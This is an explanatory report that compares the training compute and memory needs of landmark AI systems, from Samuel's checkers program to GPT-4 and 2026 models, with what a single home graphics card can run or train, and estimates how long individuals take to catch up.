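
The best evidence on data comes from a later nanochat record. In March 2026, Karpathy switched from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, to NVIDIA's ClimbMix, and training time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. He also went from 26 layers to 24 and made other changes in the meantime, so this speedup by a factor of 1.37 may not be due entirely to the data. Three other datasets he had tried made the results worse.

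The modded-nanogpt contest isolates the effect of methods and software better, because the chips and the text stay the same. By early 2025, contestants had cut the training time 15-fold and the number of training tokens 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. Nearly all the net speedup therefore came from learning more from each token. Several records came from faster code, so other changes must have added about as much time per token as the faster code saved.

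One of the most influential changes was Muon, a new rule for adjusting the parameters. Ordinary corrections to a layer tend to be large in a few directions and tiny in most others. Muon makes the corrections roughly equal in size across directions, so the network also learns from the weaker signals. Jordan estimates that Muon reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 1.5 and adds less than 2 per cent to the running time. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it.

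Most of the other gains were less original. METR classified each record by the source of its main idea and found that techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up. Adapted techniques gave a further 3.0-fold speed-up, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6-fold. Multiplied together, these roughly equal the total speed-up of 31-fold. The classification relies on one person's judgement, with help from an AI model. It covers only successful attempts, so it doesn't measure the work contestants put into failed ones.

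Gains on a small model may shrink on a larger one. By 18 October 2024, contestants had made training the 124-million-parameter model 3.75 times faster. When Jordan applied the same version of the program to 1.5 billion parameters, training was only 2.5 times cheaper than with llm.c. But some improvements carry over. In March 2026, an automated research program tested changes on a 12-layer nanochat model that then helped reduce the 24-layer model's training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

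### Measured runs on a single card

All of these runs used several data-centre chips at once. The nanochat program also works on a single chip, and Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) says the results are almost identical but take eight times as long. If the chip has less than 80 GB of memory, the owner has to reduce the number of texts it processes at once.

*Cramming* (2022), an earlier experiment by Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein, tested how good a language model one graphics card could train in a day. They tried a gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, and two workstation cards. At its peak 16-bit speed, the gaming card could do about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a day. Their model followed the design of BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in missing words and is better suited to classifying text than to writing it. They didn't count the time needed to prepare the text, or the short extra training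 for each test, toward the day.

The best model, trained on one of the workstation cards, averaged about 79 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with about 81 for the fully trained BERT. Changing the network's shape made little difference. Larger networks learned more from each token but processed fewer tokens in a day, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The most useful changes made each training step faster without shrinking the network.

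A more recent attempt to reach GPT-2's level used a gaming card. *nanochat-d24-base-champion*, by Bl4ckd09, describes a 910-million-parameter model trained with a modified nanochat on one RTX 4070, a 12 GB card that cost $599 at its launch in 2023. After about 465 hours (19 days) of training, the model scored 0.1514 on CORE, 59 per cent of GPT-2's score.

Too little computation probably doesn't explain the shortfall. The RTX 4070 can do about 58 trillion dense 16-bit FLOP per second, so at 40 per cent utilisation it would have done 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly as much as the January nanochat run. The network was narrower than Karpathy's, which may have hurt its performance. It also predicted its training text much better than new text, and another 133 hours of training widened that gap and lowered the CORE score to 0.1440. This suggests it was memorising its training text, perhaps because it was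 trained on the same pages too many times.

The six-day estimate for the reference card therefore assumes a set-up as good as Karpathy's. The cheaper RTX 5080 would need about 11 days for the same computation, if the job could be made to fit in its 16 GB of memory. By calculation, both cards would pass the one-month test, but no published run on a single gaming card appears to have reached GPT-2's CORE score.

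### Why an equal score doesn't mean an equal model

A model is usually best at predicting the kind of text it was trained on. The contest's models are trained and tested on FineWeb, while GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to. A model could therefore match GPT-2's loss on FineWeb and still be worse at continuing a news story or fiction. For the same reason, nanochat's validation losses before and after the switch to ClimbMix aren't comparable.

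CORE covers more abilities, but it is still an average, so two models can score 0.2565 with different strengths. Many of its tests use school-style questions, which probably favours a model trained on educational pages. Geiping and Goldstein's model was similarly uneven, coming close to BERT on most GLUE tests but doing much worse at judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

Nanochat's models can also be more useful than GPT-2 in ways that CORE doesn't measure. The full program includes extra training on conversations, so the finished model answers questions, whereas GPT-2 only continues text. Karpathy says talking to it is like talking to a kindergartener, though.

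Chance also matters when the scores are this close. Karpathy trained the first ClimbMix model seven times with identical settings, and its CORE scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Three of the seven were below GPT-2's score, and the average of 0.2571 was too close to it to show that the recipe was better. The next record is more convincing because its five runs averaged 0.2690.

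## Language models from GPT-3 to the present: running one at home and training one

By spring 2026, a person with one gaming graphics card could run a language model roughly as capable as the best in the world a year earlier. Training that model on the same card would probably have taken centuries.

### What the largest models took to train

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020 and described it in enough detail for others to count the operations. The model has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2, and its training run covered about 300 billion tokens:

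6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about as much computation as AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used, and it would take the reference card 120 years. OpenAI hasn't published such details for its later flagship models. Most of the other estimates in the table come from Epoch AI, and the Llama 3.1 figure is Meta's own.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Basis | Time on the reference card |
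|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | published inputs | 120 years |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | "likely" | 7,900 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | developer's figure | 14,000 years |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | "likely" | 12,000 years |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | "speculative" | 190,000 years |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | "speculative" | 25,000 years |
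| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | "likely" | 2,200 years |

A "likely" estimate can be wrong by a factor of 10, so the true time for GPT-4 could be from 800 to 80,000 years. This table, from May 2026, rates the GPT-4 estimate one grade higher than Epoch AI's documentation does. Even at the low end of the ranges, all of these runs would take far longer than one month.

A larger training run doesn't guarantee a better model. Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much computation as GPT-5 by these estimates, but it scores 147 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, while GPT-5 scores 150. Both compute figures are speculative, so the real ratio could be much smaller. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked improvements in method that other labs had made.

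A new flagship model can take less computation to train than the last. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, probably because a larger run would have delayed the release. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

Neither the developers nor Epoch AI appear to have published estimates of the training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Informal guesses of about 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest 2026 models are based on the companies' total computing capacity. For example, 200,000 H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic for three months at 40 per cent utilisation would complete 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take the reference card more than 450,000 years.

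Laboratories finish such runs by dividing the work among thousands of chips. *MegaScale* (2024), a paper from ByteDance and Peking University, describes training a model of GPT-3's size on 12,288 chips at 55 per cent utilisation. If those were A100s, they did as much useful work as 25,000 reference cards and could have repeated GPT-3's training in under two days.

### Fitting a model into memory

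The table shows how much memory a dense model with 32 billion parameters needs, and how fast home hardware could run it.

| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Size | Home hardware that can hold it | Highest speed for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 64 GB | Mac Studio (96 GB) | 13 tokens per second |
| 8-bit | 1 | 32 GB | Mac Studio (96 GB) | 26 tokens per second |
| 4-bit | 0.54 | 17 GB | reference card (32 GB) | 104 tokens per second |

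Reducing the number of bits used to store each parameter is called quantisation. A program divides the parameters into small groups and chooses a step size for each group. With 4 bits, it can record only 16 different values. If the largest parameter in a group is 0.7, for instance, the program might use steps of 0.1 and store 0.23 as 0.2. The step sizes also take up room, and Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit models rather than 0.5.

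A language model also keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a text, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for every new one. Epoch AI allows 6.6 GiB for this cache with a text of about 8,000 tokens, plus 2 GiB for other software. (A GiB is about 7 per cent larger than a GB.) For the 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the total is:

16.1 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 24.7 GiB

The model fits on the reference card, whose 32 GB equals 29.8 GiB, but not on the RTX 4090, which has only 22.4 GiB. Under the same assumptions, the RTX 4090 can hold a model with up to about 27 billion parameters, and the RTX 5090 one with up to about 40 billion.

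Longer texts lower these limits. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer and average 20,000 tokens per answer, which increases the cache to about 15 GiB. The reference card could then hold only about 25 billion parameters, unless the model used a more compact cache. The RTX 5080, the best card within the budget in October 2026, could hold only about 12 billion parameters even with the smaller cache.

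The speeds in the table account only for the time spent reading the parameters, but the computer must also read the cache. With a full 6.6 GiB cache, the reference card would slow from 104 tokens per second to about 74, which is still much faster than most people read.

Mixture-of-experts models can be faster still. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. At 4 bits it takes up 19 GB, slightly more than Google's dense Gemma 4 31B, but the card reads only 1.6 GB per token, compared with 17 GB for Gemma. Memory bandwidth would allow about 1,100 tokens per second, but other delays would keep the actual speed well below that.

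### When home computers matched GPT-3 and GPT-4

Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners can run GPT-3 itself, because OpenAI never published the parameters. But in February 2023, Meta reported that its LLaMA-13B did better than GPT-3 on most tests. Its 13 billion parameters take up about 7 GB at 4 bits each, which fits on many gaming graphics cards. Individuals could therefore run a model that matched GPT-3 on their own hardware from about 2023, some three years after GPT-3 was announced.

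GPT-4 is much larger, at 1.8 trillion parameters according to Epoch AI's data, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed that figure. At 4 bits, a model of that size would need about 970 GB of memory, the capacity of 30 reference cards. Yet by June 2024, Google's much smaller Gemma 2 27B scored slightly higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It got 36 per cent on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 31 for GPT-4, and was also narrowly ahead in users' votes and on the Capabilities Index.

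OpenAI's original GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a higher index score of 126. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 15 billion parameters, reached 131 in December 2024. This suggests that individuals could match GPT-4 at home in 2024, between one and two years after its release.

### Epoch AI's study of home models

Epoch AI measured the delay more systematically in August 2025. It found that the best models that could run on a single gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The study included models of up to 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the top gaming card, and up to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it.

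| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

For each measure, the researchers fitted one line to the best home models' scores over time and another to frontier models' scores. The lag is the average distance between the lines. The four results aren't independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. On LM Arena, home models were gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80, so the gap was closing.

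Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. In the study's data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, with about 4 billion parameters, scores 61 on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as the 60 of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. But it scores only 52 on MMLU-Pro, compared with Claude's 77, so the first test alone would give a very misleading impression of it. Tuning could explain the difference, but so could the small model's limited capacity for storing facts.

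The choice of models adds some bias in the other direction. The study includes only models that fit entirely in the card's memory, which excludes large mixture-of-experts models that an owner could run, more slowly, by keeping some parameters in the computer's ordinary memory. Epoch AI thinks including these models would modestly reduce the lag.

The study also assumes that an individual can afford an RTX 5090. A buyer limited to a 16 GB card would have been several months further behind the frontier. In the study's data, the best 8-billion-parameter model scores 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best 30-billion-parameter model scores 53. Frontier models reached those scores in September 2024 and January 2025, about four and a half months apart.

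### Whether the lag held in 2026

The study's data end in August 2025, but the Capabilities Index includes home-sized models released since then. For each home model, the table lists the first model of any kind that scored at least as high.

| Home model | Released | Index score | First model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 months |
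| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 months |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130.8 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 6 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | o1, December 2024 | 15 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months |

The lags vary so much partly because the frontier moves in jumps. If gpt-oss-20b had scored 0.2 points lower, it would have tied with o1-mini, and its lag would have been 11 months instead of 8. Epoch AI's trend line for frontier models, which smooths out the jumps, passed Gemma 4's score about 14 months before that model's release and Qwen 3.6's score about 12 and a half months before its release.

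The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Qwen 3.6 runs from 142.1 to 148.1, which would put its lag at 8 to 16 months. Nevertheless, home models seem to have fallen a few months further behind on this index since August 2025. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) put the lag at a year or less. An estimate of about a year, perhaps slightly more, fits spring 2026 better.

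Frontier models have improved since April. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, 21 points above Qwen 3.6. That gap equals about 18 months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The index data run only to mid-August, and a newer home model may have narrowed the gap.

solresol, a personal blog, put the delay for a gaming PC at 14 to 28 months in July 2026, with 16 months as the optimistic case. This is a rough estimate that adds 10 to 20 months for the step from large open-weight models to consumer cards. The evidence from the index fits the lower end of the range.

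There is less evidence for phones. A 4-billion-parameter model like Hunyuan 4B takes up 2.3 GB at 4 bits, so many phones have enough memory for one. But the index doesn't list any 2026 model known to be small enough for a phone. According to the blog, Gemma 4 E2B, a very small version of Gemma, is "pretty close" to GPT-4 Turbo from late 2023 and runs on basic office desktops, but the blog doesn't include any test results to support this.

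### Long agent tasks

An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A small early mistake can ruin the later steps, so a model that answers single questions well may still fail at such work. No published comparison appears to measure how far models small enough to run at home lag on long agent tasks.

Results for larger open-weight models suggest that the lag would be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best of them trail closed models by 4 months on the general index, 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, and about 7 months on a visual test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. The solresol blog says that open-weight models also seem further behind on long agent tasks than on standard tests, but gives no figure.

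Memory is a particular problem for agents run at home because the record of their actions keeps growing. At Epoch AI's rate of 6.6 GiB for about 8,000 tokens, a 100,000-token task would need a cache of about 80 GiB. Many newer models have much smaller caches, but the owner may still have to discard earlier steps from the record or choose a smaller model. A lag of about a year is therefore probably too optimistic for long agent tasks.

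### Open-weight models of any size

Some open-weight models are freely available but too large to run at home. When these are included, open-weight models follow the frontier much more closely. In October 2025, Epoch AI put their average lag at 3 months, or 7 points on its index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had widened slightly by May 2026, to 4 months, or 8 points. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, came about 4 months after the first closed model to reach its score.

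How far an individual open model trails closed ones depends on the test. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis index and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 scores 152.0, which Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025, about 7 months earlier. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single number because it hides which abilities the models have.

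Moonshot's Kimi K2 models have about a trillion parameters, which take up 540 GB at 4 bits, so a person would need 17 reference cards to hold one. A given level of capability therefore usually reaches home computers in two steps, first in an open-weight model that is too large for them and then in a smaller one that fits. In April 2026, Qwen 3.6 reached a level on a single gaming card that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking had become the first open-weight model to pass that level in November 2025.

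### Where a small model's ability comes from

Home models have kept up partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Ordinary text shows only which token came next. A large model can also supply a probability for every possible next token, or a worked solution to a problem for which people had recorded only the answer.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B further on solutions written by R1, its much larger reasoning model. In Epoch AI's data, the resulting model scores 62 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 47 for Alibaba's own version. On the Artificial Analysis index it scores 41, compared with 26. Both models have the same number of parameters, but DeepSeek's writes much longer answers, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

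This small model relies on two very large training runs. Alibaba's original training of Qwen2.5-32B took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI's figure for a later version of R1 is 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The reference card would need about 2,800 years to do both, but the finished model takes up only 17 GB and answers questions in seconds or minutes.

Developers also train small models on much more text than they used to. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a fixed amount of training compute gives the lowest loss at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, and Qwen2.5-32B on about 550. Qwen2.5-32B has less than a fifth of GPT-3's parameters but took 11 times as much computation to train.

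Developers train small models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends because users run the models many times and need them to fit on their hardware. A larger model trained on less text would reach the same loss with fewer training operations, but the developer trains the model only once. Epoch AI found that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold each year since 2022, and that recent models have about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

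### Fine-tuning on one card

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller amount of new text. It needs far fewer operations than the original training but can need as much memory. For each parameter, a common method stores a 16-bit value (2 bytes), a 16-bit correction (2 bytes) and two 32-bit running averages of past corrections (8 bytes). That makes 12 bytes, or 16 if the program also keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameter. At 12 bytes each, the 14.7 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-14B need 176 GB of memory.

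*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gets around the card's limit by keeping all of this in the computer's ordinary memory. The program copies one layer's parameters to the graphics card, runs that layer's calculations and then reuses the space for the next layer. On the backward pass, it copies each layer to the card again and sends the corrections back to ordinary memory, where the main processor updates the parameters. The card saves only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the rest as needed.

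The program loads the next layer while the card is still working on the current one, so that copying doesn't leave the card idle much of the time. Without this overlap, speed fell by 31 per cent in a test on a data-centre chip. The program also processes many tokens each time it loads the parameters. On an RTX 3090, processing a batch of three long texts with Qwen2.5-14B takes about 72 seconds, while copying the parameters to the card once takes about two seconds.

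With this method, Yuan and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on a single H200, a data-centre chip, in a server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. The RTX 3090 result is more relevant to individuals. With only 24 GB of memory, that card trained Qwen2.5-14B at 341 tokens per second, or about 30 trillion FLOP per second. This is 43 per cent of its dense 16-bit speed with 32-bit sums, so the 40 per cent assumed for the reference card is realistic even with this much copying.

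The amount of ordinary memory required is less clear. Yuan and colleagues report 104 GB for this run, on a workstation with 251 GB, but their own minimum of 12 bytes per parameter implies 176 GB. A buyer would be safer planning for 176 GB. Few home computers have that much memory, and it was expensive in late 2026.

Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 38 to 93 per cent. The improvement on new problems is probably much smaller. The dataset contains many reworded versions of the same problems, and Yuan and colleagues divided it at random, so the test set probably contains problems very similar to the training examples. The results support what they mainly set out to show, that the method learns as well as ordinary training.

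Low-rank adapters, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, reduce the memory needed instead of moving the data elsewhere. The training program leaves the original parameters unchanged. It adds two thin tables for each large table of parameters and trains only the thin ones, whose product acts as a correction to the large one. A layer of Qwen2.5-14B might include a table of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers, or 26 million parameters. Two thin tables of 5,120 by 16 together have 164,000, or 0.6 per cent as many.

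Only the adapters need running averages and stored corrections, so the large model can stay in 4-bit form. The reference card can then fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model if the training texts are fairly short. Adapters reduce memory use much more than computation, which falls only from about 6N to 4N operations per token. The program still has to pass every token forward through the whole model and work back through all the layers, and it skips only the calculation of how each original parameter should change. Adapters are also less suitable for teaching a model a large amount of new material, because they can change the model only in limited ways.

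### What fits and what finishes

Memory and time limit home training separately. The table assumes 40 per cent utilisation and 12 bytes per parameter for full training.

| Job | Memory needed | Training compute | Time on the reference card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters for a 32-billion-parameter model, 10 million tokens | about 20 to 30 GB | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 4 hours |
| Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-14B, 100 million tokens | 176 GB | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 29 hours |
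| Original training of Qwen2.5-14B, 18 trillion tokens | 176 GB | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 600 years |
| Original training of GPT-3, 300 billion tokens | 2,100 GB | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 120 years |

Training Qwen2.5-14B from scratch needs the same memory as fine-tuning it but takes 180,000 times as long. MegaTrain helps with the memory but doesn't reduce the number of operations. In a month, the RTX 3090 could process about 0.9 billion tokens, one twenty-thousandth of the number Alibaba used to train the model.

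An individual training a model from scratch on the reference card would have about 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP available in a month. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best use of that compute would be to train a model slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2, with about 1.4 billion parameters, on about 27 billion tokens.

Better methods should eventually bring GPT-3's level within reach, but estimates of how soon differ greatly. Epoch AI says that improvements in technique and data reduce the computation needed to develop a model by a factor of about three each year. Six years at that rate would reduce GPT-3's 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP to 4.3 × 10²⁰, which would take the reference card two months. Two analyses found a slower rate for GPT-2, a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. After six years at that rate, the training would still take the card five to seven years.

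Phi-2, a small model Microsoft released in December 2023, supports the slower estimate. It has 2.7 billion parameters and took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, which would take nearly nine years on the reference card. It scores 107 on the Capabilities Index, compared with 100 for LLaMA-13B, the model that beat GPT-3 on most tests, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Phi-2 also learned partly from text written by a larger model, so the nine years don't include all the computation behind it. No one appears to have published a run that reached GPT-3's level from scratch on a single gaming card.

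## The cases compared: how long individuals took to catch up

Individuals have usually been able to run a system as good as each landmark within a few years, and recently within one or two. Training has become much harder to match. Of the landmarks after AlexNet, a home computer could probably train only GPT-2 and an early version of AlphaGo, and in both cases this conclusion rests on calculation alone.

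| System | Year | Computation | Matched in speed | Matched in running | Matched in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | 1959 | 4.3 × 10⁸ operations | 1977 | 1982 | 1982 |
| Zip code reader | 1989 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | by 1994 | about 1989 | about 1989 |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP | by 1997 | about 1995 | 1997 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 200 million positions per second | about 2025 | 2006 | little training needed |
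| Watson | 2011 | 8.2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second | 2022, in 32-bit only | 2024, for answers only | not by 2026 (600 years for the language model that matched it) |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2012 | 2012 | 2012 |
| AlphaGo | 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | not by 2026 (5 times too slow) | 2018 | not by 2026 (1 to 10 months) |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1 to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | not by 2026 (75 times too slow) | 2019 | 2024, by calculation |
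| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | not by 2026 | 2023 | not by 2026 (2 months to 7 years) |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | not by 2026 | 2024 | not by 2026 (7,900 years with the original method) |

Computation means training compute, except for Deep Blue and Watson, where it means speed. For Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo, the speed test uses the machine that competed, and for the other systems it uses the machine that trained them. The gaps in brackets are for the reference card.

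The AlphaGo figure is Epoch AI's estimate for the version that beat Lee Sedol. Epoch AI also lists the 2015 version at 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly five times the count used earlier for that version. If the higher figure is right, the reference card would need 53 days instead of 11 to train the 2015 version, which would then fail the one-month test too.

Between Samuel's program and GPT-4, training compute rose by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁶, while the time before individuals could run an equally good system fell from 23 years to less than two. Individuals could not match Samuel's program until they could buy a computer with enough memory. For AlphaGo and GPT-3, gaming cards were already fast enough, but individuals had to wait until somebody published a trained network. The waits for Deep Blue and Watson were 9 and 13 years, because IBM kept both systems to itself and other people matched them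 with different methods.

### How fast training compute grew

Home computers kept up with training until about 2012 because the computation behind landmark systems grew no faster than home hardware improved. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable learning systems and found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010. It therefore grew 1.5 times a year, about as fast as instructions per second per dollar grew over those decades. After 2010 the doubling time fell to about 6 months.

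| Estimate | Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary systems | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest systems | 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 15 | 3.4 months | 12 times |
| Epoch AI | since 2010 | 428 | 5.6 months | 4.4 times |

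OpenAI's doubling time is much shorter than the others, mainly because its data end with AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero came only five years after AlexNet, the first system in the series, and used 300,000 times as much computation. Those two systems alone imply a doubling every 3.3 months. But GPT-3, released more than two years after AlphaGo Zero, used about the same amount of computation. The doubling time is 4.7 months from AlexNet to GPT-3, and 5.1 months from AlexNet to Grok 4.

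When Sevilla and colleagues limited their own data to OpenAI's period, they got 3.7 months, so the two datasets agree. They suggest that either growth slowed after 2017 or companies started a separate series of very expensive projects in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo. They prefer the second explanation because it fits later systems better and because companies had begun to spend far more on single projects. The evidence for two separate trends is modest, though, because they first picked out the large systems by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. Epoch AI takes a simpler approach in its study of the largest models and leaves out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master because of their practice games.

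Epoch AI's headline figure is 4.4 times a year, but the results table on the same page gives 4.7, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The difference is too small to affect any of the dates here. Growth at the frontier is slightly faster, at about 5 times a year for leading language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate for the most compute-intensive models.

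### The wait for home training

The time until a home computer can repeat a training run follows from two numbers. One is the gap, meaning the operations needed divided by the operations a home card can do in a month. The other is how much faster home hardware gets each year. If hardware becomes g times faster each year, after t years it is gᵗ times faster, and the wait ends when gᵗ equals the gap:

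waiting time in years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth of home hardware)

For GPT-3, the gap is 3.2 × 10²³ ÷ 2.2 × 10²⁰, or about 1,450. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, gives growth of 36 per cent a year in 16-bit arithmetic. This covers machine-learning hardware in general, but top gaming cards have improved at almost the same pace. Hardware alone therefore gives:

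log(1,450) ÷ log(1.36) ≈ 24 years

That would be about 2050, thirty years after GPT-3 appeared. Better methods shorten the wait. Since 2020 they have reduced the number of operations needed, and they will presumably keep reducing it.

| Assumption | Gap in October 2026 | Yearly growth | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware only | 1,450 | 1.36 | 24 years | about 2050 |
| Methods also improve 1.65 times a year | 72 | 2.24 | 5 years | about 2032 |
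| Methods also improve 3 times a year | 2 | 4.08 | 6 months | spring 2027 |

Epoch AI has also estimated that the computation needed for a given capability falls faster, by about sixfold each year. This estimate comes from frontier models and probably doesn't apply to runs small enough for one card. At that rate, the reference card could already train a model as good as GPT-3 in about a day, which is hard to believe, since the best public recipes need about six days on that card just to match GPT-2.

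The first row of the table may overestimate how fast home hardware will improve, because it ignores the rising price of gaming cards. If home hardware improved only as fast as gaming cards' speed per dollar, which doubled every 3.1 years, the wait would be 33 years. Memory should be less of an obstacle. Training GPT-3 needs about 66 times the reference card's memory, and if capacity keeps doubling every 3.2 years, a card will have enough in about 19 years.

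By the same reasoning, the wait grows longer for each new generation of models. A frontier model released a year later takes 5 times as much computation, but home hardware is only 1.36 times as fast by then, so the gap on release day is 3.7 times as large. With hardware improvements alone, closing the extra gap takes another log(3.7) ÷ log(1.36), or 4.2 years. If methods also improve by 1.65 times a year, a release one year later adds about 1.6 years to the wait, and if they improve by 3 times a year, it adds about 0.9 years. The wait would stop growing only if the largest training runs grew no faster than home hardware improved.

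### Why running has stayed close

An individual can run a published model without repeating its training, and the computation needed to run models grows more slowly than the computation to train them. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 5 times as much training compute makes the model about 2.2 times larger and trains it on about 2.2 times as much text, but only the increase in size makes it harder to run.

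Even so, 2.2 times a year is faster than the growth in gaming cards' memory, which is about 1.24 times a year. Better small models have made up the difference. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studied the cost of running models on standard tests, found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. These are data-centre prices, which also depend on competition and on serving many users at once, so a home user's gain is probably smaller.

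Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare people on a fixed budget with laboratories whose spending grows by a factor of 3.57 each year. They assume a budget of 10⁻⁸ dollars per token for running a model and estimate that it can effectively pay for a model 9 times larger each year. A model 9 times larger corresponds to about 81 times as much training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows only fivefold a year. In their calculation, someone on this budget can soon run the best model available.

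That hasn't happened at home. Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 12 months in 2025, and the lag was about a year in spring 2026. One reason is that Gundlach and colleagues count only the cost per token, whereas a person at home also needs enough memory to hold the model.

Their model of training leads to a more surprising result, that the gap in ability can shrink while the gap in computation grows. It uses this formula for the loss of a well-trained model, where C is training compute:

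loss = 1,070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30 per cent of the avoidable loss, the part above 1.7. When little avoidable loss remains, even a huge advantage in computation lowers the loss only slightly. Suppose a person and a laboratory both start with $1,000, hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods by a factor of 2.8, and only the laboratory increases its spending. The difference in loss peaks at 0.20 after about 3.3 years, when the laboratory has 70 times as much computation as the person. After ten years the laboratory has about 340,000 times as much, but the difference has fallen to 0.09.

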